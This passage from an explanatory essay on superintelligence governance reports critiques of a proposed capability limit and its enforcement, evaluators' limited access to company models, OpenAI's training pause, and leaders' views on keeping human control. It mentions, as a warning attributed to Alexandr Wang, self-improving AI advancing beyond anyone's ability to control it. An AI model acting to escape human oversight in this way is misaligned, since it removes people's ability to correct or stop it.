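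Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Perplexity is also a poor measure for inspectors to rely on, because outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. Embedded evaluators might do better, but Mowshowitz reports that companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An arrangement like this might satisfy builders who already want to be careful, but it would be much less likely to stop one who wanted to cheat.

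Some builders have nevertheless slowed down without an agreement. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and it says the pause had "a real competitive cost". The pause is small compared with the year or two that Amodei wants, but it shows that builders still have some choice despite competition.

Other leaders disagree about what people need to protect. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that self-improving AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to control it. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft thought enforceable rules mattered more than predicting when superintelligence would arrive. Gary Marcus complained that ordinary people have little say in which dangerous products companies release.

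Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI's refusal alone would not keep people in control if others would build it anyway, so Altman and Brockman ask every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. That request makes sense only if people can agree not to build something, which Altman told Musk in 2015 was almost certainly impossible.
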